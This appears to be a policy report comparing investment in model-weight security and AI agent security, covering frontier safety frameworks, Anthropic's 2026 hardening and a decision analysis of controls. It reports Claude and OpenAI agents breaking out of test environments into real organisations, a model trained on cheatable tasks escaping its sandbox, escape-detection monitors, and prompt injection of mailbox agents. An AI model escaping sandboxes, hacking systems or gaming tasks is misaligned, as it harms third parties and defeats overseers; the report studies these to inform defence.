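The largest developers each have a frontier safety framework, a voluntary policy that ties precautions to what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four capability thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

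Three of the thresholds involve stolen weights. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft if a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends stronger security, roughly RAND's SL4, if a model could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons or could automate AI research.

Anthropic promises less than that for itself. For new weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3. For automated research, it will fund "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched them. Under earlier versions of its policy, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make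 sense only if other companies match them. The company still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

The SL4 recommendation also depends on politics, because Anthropic would set the level by the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. Members of the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The regime would therefore have to be very reliable, since a member that later broke the rules could keep any weights it had copied.

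The fourth threshold mostly concerns the developer's own agents. It covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, which Anthropic expects to appear first inside AI companies. The recommended precautions include dividing up access, reviewing code and monitoring the models. The policy deals only with catastrophic risks, so it doesn't cover a hostile email that empties a bookkeeper's mailbox.

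This emphasis partly reflects the policy's age. Anthropic wrote the first version in September 2023. Language models were then "essentially chat interfaces", the company said when it explained its rewrite of the policy. Anthropic now defines security somewhat more broadly, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes sabotage and manipulation of its models as well as theft.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who helped write RAND's report on weights, criticizes the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nevo points out that DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 doesn't stop criminal syndicates or insiders. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI later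 tightened access to its weights, after its own agents broke into another company.

The European Union comes closest to a binding rule. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must specify which attackers their defences should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The chapter also covers models that might copy themselves out of a company's systems.

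### Promises about agents

The best-known list of dangers to agents comes from OWASP, a non-profit whose rankings of web security flaws programmers have used for two decades. Its top ten for agentic applications, published in December 2025, consists of goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised supply chains, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The list leaves out theft of weights, which is reasonable because it is aimed at people who build products on somebody else's model, and most of them have no secret weights to lose.

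NIST, the American standards agency, began work on agent security later, asking companies and researchers in January 2026 for advice on how to secure agents. The Frontier Model Forum thinks NIST's general security standards are still relevant to the machines and networks that agents run on, but adds that agents pose problems existing frameworks were not designed to address.

| Document | Weights | Agents | Whom it binds |
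|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Yes | Mainly its own agents, as possible saboteurs | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, 2025 | Yes, but only DeepMind's sets a RAND level, according to Nevo | Mainly models that might work against their developer | Each company, by its own choice |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Yes | Models that might copy themselves out | Companies that sign; the AI Act behind it is law |
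| SL5 Task Force's draft standard | Yes | No specific measures yet | Nobody |
| NIST's general security standards | Only as one more kind of sensitive data | The machines and networks they run on | US federal agencies; other organisations by contract or choice |
| OWASP's agentic top ten | No | Yes | Nobody |

The developers' documents are mostly about protecting weights, and the one for people who build agents is about protecting agents. None of the documents in the table requires anyone to protect the bookkeeper's mailbox, though privacy law and her company's contracts may.

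### What Anthropic moved in 2026

In early April, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took priority over other work where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

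Anthropic's reasons concerned both weights and agents. Its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. Its staff were also using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing access controls and monitoring were not built for, and its security team could not keep up with the pace of new infrastructure.

Much of the work also served both purposes. Anthropic cut the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Those limits would constrain both a thief and a misbehaving agent. The figure of 150 engineers therefore can't be divided between the two problems, and some of those engineers were working on reliability, which may have had little to do with attackers.

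Anthropic admits that its hardening effort missed the environments where models take tests, particularly those run by outside companies. In one of these, somebody had left internet access open by mistake, and Claude models broke into real organisations. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, uses Anthropic's answers to date the first of these incidents to April, the month the hardening effort began. Nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Stronger security on Anthropic's own servers would not have prevented the break-ins, because the agents were already outside them.

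Both companies then expanded their monitoring of their agents. Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action before the tool runs and alerts a person. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and introduced monitoring that should alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent might therefore have up to an hour to act, and it can try a stolen password in seconds. Anthropic's classifier acts sooner, but only on behaviour it recognises.

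Anthropic also studied why models misbehave. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. To see what such tasks do, its researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models behaved less badly. Anthropic ran this experiment itself, but the result suggests that checking training tasks is partly security work.

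### The delayed training run

The second shift was mainly about weights. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed rules for AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps Anthropic was already taking. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about delaying the next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment with its developer's intentions. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. According to the Associated Press story in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he may extend it if he is not satisfied in January.

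Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of the dozens it had already moved. The company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

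Outsiders cannot check the delay directly. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. But the same post also contains the best evidence that the delay is real. In October, Anthropic had told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so the prospectus is more persuasive than the essay.

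A six-week delay is noticeable if Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

### The case for weights first

Nevo argues that if American national security came to depend tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. A mail company can narrow the permissions on an agent's access token in an afternoon, but nobody can buy a shielded data centre or a redesigned chip that quickly. A developer cannot recover a stolen copy of its weights, so defences started after the first theft come too late for that model.

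He proposes that the American government develop the option before deciding whether to use it. The government would first fund research on tamper-resistant hardware and secure software, then small pilot facilities that run models but do not pretrain them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale, government-owned facilities would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. Every three months, the intelligence agencies would use real spying techniques to test the security of strategically important AI systems.

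The SL5 Task Force shares this aim. The group warns on its project page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that without a special effort, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The December assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 make that fear easier to understand. Rosen, whose judgement of the two companies accompanied those assessments, also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with both companies, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

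Preparation time is a strong argument for starting the slow items, such as chips and buildings, now. It doesn't show that the next engineer a company hires should guard weights instead of agents, so it supports less than "weights first" implies. Nevo's plan is compatible with this narrower conclusion, because he says that creating the option need not slow AI development or require anyone to use every tool immediately.

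### The case for agents first

People who would secure agents first can point to damage that has already happened. Thieves have stolen apparently real keys from companies that host models, and coding assistants have sent real passwords to outside services. By contrast, the public record of stolen frontier weights consists of two leaks, neither known to be the work of a state. Agents also put many more organisations at risk, because any business can connect one to its email, while only a few companies hold the most valuable weights.

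Agent defences also take effect quickly. A company that gives its agent a read-only token is safer the same day, without waiting for a government programme or a new generation of chips. A business that only uses AI doesn't really have to choose between protecting agents and protecting weights, because someone else guards the weights. The disagreement is mainly about how developers, which must protect both, should divide their effort, and how public money should be spent.

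This argument's weakness is that it counts only known attacks, and a state's theft of a model may never be discovered. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of the harm they do. Ten thousand hijacked mailboxes at $5,000 each would cost $50 million. If a stolen model helped someone carry out one attack on a hospital network or an electricity grid, the loss could be far larger, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is. People who put protecting weights first generally think the chance is high enough to matter, and the two sides would still disagree about this even if they agreed on every recorded incident.

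### Who pays and who loses

Some of the disagreement may be about who should pay. Customers have a reason to demand safer agents, because an agent that leaks invoices exposes the customer's own data. If a state steals a model and uses it to attack other countries' hospitals, most of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the developer. On this argument, customers will pay for agent security but not for enough weight security, so governments should concentrate on weights.

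Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime, which doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime. He adds that a company falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Anthropic now gives a similar reason for not committing itself to the recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

Developers have a commercial interest in protecting their weights, as Nevo acknowledges. A rival with a stolen copy could undercut the company that paid for the training, and Anthropic told its investors about the work to prevent theft. Whether this interest leads to enough security depends on how much of the total harm the developer would bear. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and everyone else $9 billion, and a new control would lower the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. The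 control is worth $10 million a year to the developer and $100 million to society. If it costs $30 million a year, a company that considers only its own losses won't buy it.

The gap should be widest for thieves who don't compete with the developer. A foreign company that sells a copied model takes customers from the developer, while an intelligence service that secretly uses a copy to break into government ministries may cost the developer nothing. Commercial interest therefore gives developers more reason to protect against industrial spies than against the states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

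The first half of the argument is weaker. The organisations that Claude models broke into were not using those agents, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the break-in there. Even the bookkeeper's mailbox contains her suppliers' bank details, and the suppliers had no say in how she set up her agent. Customers also can't easily judge what they are buying. They may never learn of an attack that leaves the agent's answer looking normal, and the attack success rates that developers publish come from tests that are hard to compare.

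Legislation could partly address both weight security and agent security. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law treat the unauthorised removal of a powerful model's weights as a critical safety incident. Amodei's November plan would require companies to assess their security and monitoring before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could stop them if the risk was unacceptable. A developer's own agents might reach the weights during internal use, so this rule would apply to both problems. It would do much less for the suppliers in the bookkeeper's mailbox, whose protection depends on what her company allows its agent to do.

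## Which investments keep their value whichever form dominates?

A developer setting next year's security budget doesn't know whether its customers will mostly ask questions or mostly hand over tasks. For each item, it can estimate how much harm the spending would prevent if hosted services dominated and how much if agents did. An investment is form-independent if it would prevent about the same amount of harm in both cases.

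An investment can have the same value whichever form dominates and still not be a good one. For example, guarding a server that holds a copy of an open-weight model prevents no meaningful amount of theft under either form.

The ratings also depend on who is spending. They assume a developer that runs its own secret model and sells access to it in both forms. A company that only rents an agent has no weights to protect, so it isn't responsible for much of the list below. The ratings are this report's own analysis, and a reader who weighs the evidence differently could reasonably change several of them.

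| Investment | Worth if services dominate | Worth if agents dominate | Depends on where the weights sit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access management | High | High | No | A stolen key can open a weight server or a mailbox |
| Egress limits | High | High | Partly | A cap on volume slows weight theft, and a list of allowed destinations also restrains agents |
| Hardware attestation and confidential computing | High | High | Yes | They protect weights and customers' text in memory, whatever the request is |
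| Software supply-chain integrity | High | High | No | A poisoned library can run beside the weights or inside an agent's tool |
| Staff vetting | Medium | Medium | Yes | Anyone who can reach the weights is a risk under either form |
| Logging | High | High | No | Investigators need to know who opened which file, and which tools an agent used |
| Incident response | High | High | No | Someone has to cancel keys, isolate machines and warn customers |
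| Isolated SL5 facilities | High for the most dangerous models, low for others | The same | Yes | They mainly protect unreleased models, which customers don't use in either form |
| Query monitoring against distillation | High | Medium | Yes | Copying is probably harder to recognise in long, varied agent sessions |
| Separation of customers' data | High | Medium | Yes | With agents, more of the exposed data sits in mailboxes and files outside the provider's servers |
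| Injection resistance | Low | High | No | A hijacked chat gives a wrong answer, while a hijacked agent acts |
| Tracking of data origin | Low | High | No | It matters when text from a stranger can determine an action |
| Tool vetting | Low | High | No | A bounded service has few tools or none |
| Delegated identity, meaning logins that show which agent is acting for whom | Low | High | No | Only agents act in other systems on a user's behalf |
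| Sandboxes for agents | Low | High | No | They limit what an agent's commands and code can reach |

### The harder ratings

Some investments that are useful under either form still need adjusting when usage changes. An egress limit set as a percentage of traffic lets more data out as agents write more, so the provider has to tighten it. Logging also has to change, because a log of staff logins would miss most of what an agent does. The Frontier Model Forum warns that monitoring built around actions that people start may not be enough for agents that run long jobs and pass work to other agents. It also wants new methods that keep agents visible without invading users' privacy.

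Attestation keeps its value whichever form dominates because it checks the machine, not the request. As a chip starts up, it measures the software it is running and signs the result with a key protected by the hardware. Another computer can check the signature before sending the weights to the chip. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to prove their identity this way without relying on the computer they are installed in. Attestation helps against a thief who has tampered with a server, but it doesn't protect the bookkeeper whose agent reads a hostile email, because a server running exactly the approved software can still produce the request to forward her invoices.

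The rating for query monitoring is the least certain. Records of agents' work may be more valuable to a copier than chat answers, which would make monitoring more important under agents. But each agent session includes the customer's own files and web pages, so two accounts working through the same list of problems may look less alike. Nobody has published a comparison of how well providers detect copying in the two forms. If detection works equally well in both, query monitoring would belong with the investments that keep their value whichever form dominates.

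Separating customers' data is only slightly more valuable if services dominate than if agents do. When customers use agents, the provider still has to keep one customer's text away from another's, but this prevents a smaller share of the possible harm because an attacker can also target the mailbox directly.

Moving the weights can change an investment's rating more than switching from chat to agents. If a bank installs the developer's secret model on its own servers, the developer can no longer vet the people who work near those servers and may not see the queries. Attestation then becomes more valuable, because it is one of the few protections the developer can still check remotely. If the developer instead publishes the weights, it has no reason to monitor queries for attempts to copy that model, and an SL5 building would have nothing secret left to protect. The bank or a downloader would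 still need vetted tools and keys with narrow permissions for any agent it ran.

The low ratings under services also depend on the developer not using agents itself. A developer whose customers only chat with its models may still have hundreds of agents writing code inside its network, and those agents need sandboxes.

### What experts rank highest

Two studies have asked experts to rank work on AI security, though neither asked how the rankings would change with the deployment form.

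*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas they knew, and 53 responded. They gave each area two scores out of 5, one for importance and one for how much progress an extra $10 million could buy within two years. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 experts at a workshop rated the importance of possible projects, and seven others estimated the effort each would take. The paper weighted the five-point importance scale so that the top rating counted as 100, the next as 10 and the middle one as 1.

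Their results for some of the investments above, or close relatives, were:

| Area | Importance, out of 5 (O'Brien and colleagues) | Progress for $10 million, out of 5 (O'Brien and colleagues) | Importance, out of 100 (Gekker and colleagues) | Cost-effectiveness (Gekker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | – | – |
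| Tamper-proof module for weights | – | – | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | – | – |
| Background checks for staff | – | – | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| Incident response | 3.86, together with monitoring | 3.71, together with monitoring | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | – | – |
| Permissions for agents | – | – | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Defence against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | – | – |

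Both groups thought confidential computing was important but difficult. The workshop experts agreed more closely on its importance than on that of almost any other item on their list. This supports the high rating in the durability table, though the difficulty suggests that a developer can't simply buy the technology ready-made.

The results for agents are less consistent. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, agent monitoring ranked fourth of 76 areas by the product of the two scores, while injection defence ranked only 51st. Injection defence may have ranked low partly because the survey counted an area as important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, which a hijacked mailbox is very unlikely to cause. Only four people rated injection defence, and they answered in early 2025 or just before, so they could not take the incidents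 of 2026 into account.

Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked permissions for agents third in importance, but the project did badly on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated as:

**cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

If nine groups already work on a problem, a tenth group gets credit for only a tenth of the value. This rule is sensible for a charity choosing a new research project, but it is a poor guide for a company deciding whether to narrow its own agents' permissions, because narrowing them is just as useful when other people are writing about it.

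Small differences in these scores mean little. The highest rating is worth 90 points more than the second-highest, so if one of the 14 experts moved from the second-highest to the highest, the average would rise by 6.4 points. Agent permissions and confidential computing are only 3.3 points apart, so one changed vote could have reversed their order.

Some of the authors also stand to gain. Three work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, and another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for agents. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Sella Nevo, who proposed the national effort to reach SL5, is a senior author, so the study isn't independent support for his plan.

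Experts also disagree considerably about physical and personnel security. Data centre security had one of the widest spreads of scores in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, and background checks had an above-average spread at the workshop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split over soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. Both groups may be right if they were picturing different attackers, so a developer has to decide which attacker it needs to stop before using either opinion.

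*Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017), an older study of ordinary computer security, came closer to testing durability. It varied how uncertain costs were and calculated the best set of security controls each time. One control appeared in every set and another in nearly all of them. Uncertainty about costs affected the choice most when the budget was small, as one would expect, since a company that can afford nearly every control has few choices to make.

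### An example with two controls

Suppose a developer can afford only one of two controls. The first is shared: it protects weights, customers' data and agents alike. The second protects only agents. The values are invented, in arbitrary units of harm prevented:

| | Services dominate | Agents dominate | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent-only control | 2 | 9 | 4 |

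Let *p* be the probability that agents dominate. The shared control is worth 6 whatever happens. The expected value of the agent-only control is:

**9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 7*p***

The agent-only control's expected value exceeds 6 when *p* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. At 50% it is 5.5, so the developer should buy the shared control. At 70% it is 6.9, so the agent-only control is better.

A developer that doesn't trust its estimate of *p* can compare regrets instead. Regret is the difference between the value it got and the most it could have got under the form that came to dominate. If it buys the agent-only control and services dominate, it gets 2 when it could have had 6, a regret of 4. If it buys the shared control and agents dominate, it gets 6 when it could have had 9, a regret of 3. The shared control has the smaller worst-case regret, so a developer using this rule would buy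 it.

Infrastructure planners often use this rule, which they sometimes call "Least Worst Regret". According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), it appeals partly because it is cautious and needs no probabilities. Ignoring probabilities is also a weakness, because a developer that is 90% sure its customers want agents would still buy the shared control, even though the agent-only control has an expected value of 8.3.

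The result also depends on the invented values. Suppose the developer uses agents internally, so that the agent-only control is worth 4 even if the developer's customers only chat. The probability needed to justify the control then falls from 57% to 40%. The control's worst regret falls to 2, so the regret rule now supports it too. A developer should therefore put more effort into estimating how exposed its own agents are than into making its market forecast more precise.

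### Buying more than one

A real budget covers many controls, and each further unit of spending on the same control usually prevents less harm. Suppose the developer can now afford two units, and a second unit of either control is worth half as much as the first:

| Purchase | Services dominate | Agents dominate | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units of the shared control | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| One unit of each | 8 | 15 | 1 |
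| Two units of the agent-only control | 3 | 13.5 | 6 |

Buying one of each is now better than doubling the shared control if the probability that agents dominate is above 1/7 (about 14%). It also has by far the smallest worst-case regret. The first unit of a form-independent control is easy to justify, but later units may not be. A developer that already manages its keys well could get more from vetting its agents' tools.

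The table adds the controls' values together, which fails if an attacker can choose the easier way in. If stealing a key and hijacking an agent would each work 20% of the time, halving only the chance of key theft achieves nothing against an attacker who switches to hijacking. Halving both brings the attacker's best chance down to 10%. Rating each control on its own would therefore miss the value of having both. Real attackers don't always know which way is easiest, but a well-resourced one can try several.

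Controls combine better when an attack has to pass them one after another. If a filter stops nine in ten prompt injections and an access token with narrow permissions makes nine in ten of the rest harmless, only one in 100 does damage, provided the same trick doesn't defeat both.

In *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015) tested ways to choose a whole set of controls at once. One method models each control as a game between a defender and an attacker, then searches for the best combination the budget allows. They also examined indirect costs, which the two-control example ignores. For an AI laboratory, the largest is probably researchers' time. If a shared control prevents 6 units of harm but delays research by the equivalent of 5, only 1 unit of benefit remains to justify its price.

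### Years for a building, months for software

The example also assumes that the developer has to choose now, which may not be true if it can add the agent-only control quickly later. Suppose the values of 6 and 9 cover five years, and installing the agent-only control takes three months. A developer that starts with the shared control and finds that agents dominate loses the extra 3 units for only a twentieth of the period, or about 0.15 units. It also has to pay for the second control, but it can wait to see whether agents dominate before buying it.

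Nobody can add an SL5 facility in three months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say companies can't quickly set up physical infrastructure, personnel programmes or supply-chain assurance. The strictest facilities need specialised construction and accreditation, which can take years. Acting late is even harder with chips, because a company has to talk to the manufacturer while the design is still being planned. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a buyer can't gain influence over the design afterwards.

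The value of preparing early depends on how much waiting it saves. Suppose, for illustration, that once a model needs SL5, each year without adequate protection causes a loss of 5 units. Building a facility from scratch takes four years. Spending 3 units now on a site, chip features and staff checks would cut the wait to six months, which is the SL5 Task Force's target. If the need arises, this preparation saves three and a half years, or 17.5 units, so it is worthwhile if the chance of needing SL5 is above 3 ÷ 17.5, or about 17%.

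The same calculation gives a different result for agent software. If waiting takes three months and a year's exposure costs 5 units, preparation can save at most 1.25 units, so there is little reason to spend 3 units on it.

This is the strongest argument for spending on SL5 before anyone knows whether it will be necessary, and it doesn't depend on agents or services becoming dominant. But the calculation spreads the loss evenly over time. A state might steal the weights in the first week, and then even a six-month wait would be too long. Preparations also become outdated. A building planned around one generation of accelerators may not have the power or cooling for the next, so the developer has to keep paying to maintain the option. And the 17% applies only to a cheap first step, so it doesn't justify immediately spending the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo expects full-scale facilities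 to cost.

Some agent defences also take a long time to build. A company can give its own agent a read-only token today, but proper delegated identity requires mail companies, websites and standards bodies to agree on how an agent should identify itself. The Frontier Model Forum also describes possible web standards that would let sites declare which content is meant for AI systems. A single company can't finish this work quickly, so it should join in early even if it is unsure how many of its customers will use agents.

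### If services and agents coexist

Someone could object that the comparison rests on a false choice. People already use the same model to answer questions and to carry out tasks, so a developer has to protect both uses rather than predict which will dominate.

The two forms will probably coexist, but budgets will still be limited. An engineer who spends a month checking agents' tools can't spend that month securing weight servers. Developers therefore have to decide how much to spend on each form, rather than which one to prepare for. If harm rises in proportion to use, the earlier formula still works with *p* as the share of use that goes through agents. If a developer can buy only one control, the agent-only control is the better choice once that share exceeds 57%. A developer can measure the share from its own records, which is easier than forecasting it.

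Harm doesn't always rise in proportion to use, however. Even if 95% of a laboratory's traffic is chat, one internal agent that can log in to the machines holding the weights should immediately get a sandbox and keys with narrow permissions. Share of traffic is a bad guide for protecting a single critical server, though it is a reasonable one for protecting thousands of similar mailboxes.

The coexistence of both forms also makes form-independent investments more attractive. A developer with both kinds of customer gets the full value of access management from each, and has no period when half of its security spending protects a product nobody uses.

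### If models stop falling for injections

Claude Opus 5's results suggest another objection. If each new model resists injection better than the last, a company that buys elaborate defences today may not need them after the next release.

In the two-control example, suppose better models would reduce the agent-only control's worth under agents from 9 to 3, and let *q* be the probability that this happens soon. The control's expected worth under agents is then 9 − 6*q*. If *q* is 50%, that equals 6, so the agent-only control would be no better than the shared control even if the developer were certain that agents would dominate.

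The objection is serious, but it applies much more to some agent defences than to others. Filters and resistance training are meant to stop models from obeying hostile text, so they lose most of their value if models no longer obey it. Companies should treat them as a running cost and avoid long contracts. Checks on payment details and narrow permissions are more likely to last, because they also guard against false invoices, ordinary mistakes and stolen keys.

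Better resistance to injection may also lead people to trust agents with more. The bookkeeper who now lets her agent list invoices might let it pay them. If attacks succeed a tenth as often but users give each agent access to ten times as much money, the expected loss stays the same. Injection defences would become unnecessary only if resistance grew faster than people's willingness to rely on agents, and nobody has shown that it will.

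### If attackers have better AI too

Attackers also use AI, and this could change how hard it is to steal weights and to hijack agents. Gekker and colleagues describe tools that find software flaws faster, deceive more people at once and shorten the time an attack takes. Nevo argues that attackers will benefit first, because they can try a new tool the day it appears, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and install it across critical systems.

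Cheaper attacks hurt probabilistic controls most. These controls stop only some attempts, so ten times as many attempts produce roughly ten times as many successes. A mail token that doesn't permit sending blocks every request to send, however many an attacker makes, as long as the mail server's software is sound. Better AI may find flaws in that software, so companies will need to fix them faster.

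Measures that require a person to act before they take effect also lose value. Under either form, the value of incident response will increasingly depend on whether software can cancel a key or cut a connection before anyone reads the alarm.

Physical barriers should hold up better. Gekker and colleagues point out that an AI agent can't plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook without human help. It can try to persuade an employee to do these things, so the security of an isolated building still depends on the people inside it. But recruiting each accomplice takes more time and carries a greater risk of exposure than sending another million packets of data.

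Defenders can use AI for the same kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum lists penetration testing, threat detection and finding the causes of failures among the jobs agents might do for them. Whether this offsets the attackers' advantage depends partly on how quickly a company can act on what its agents find, because attackers can exploit a flaw until it is fixed, however quickly an AI discovered it.
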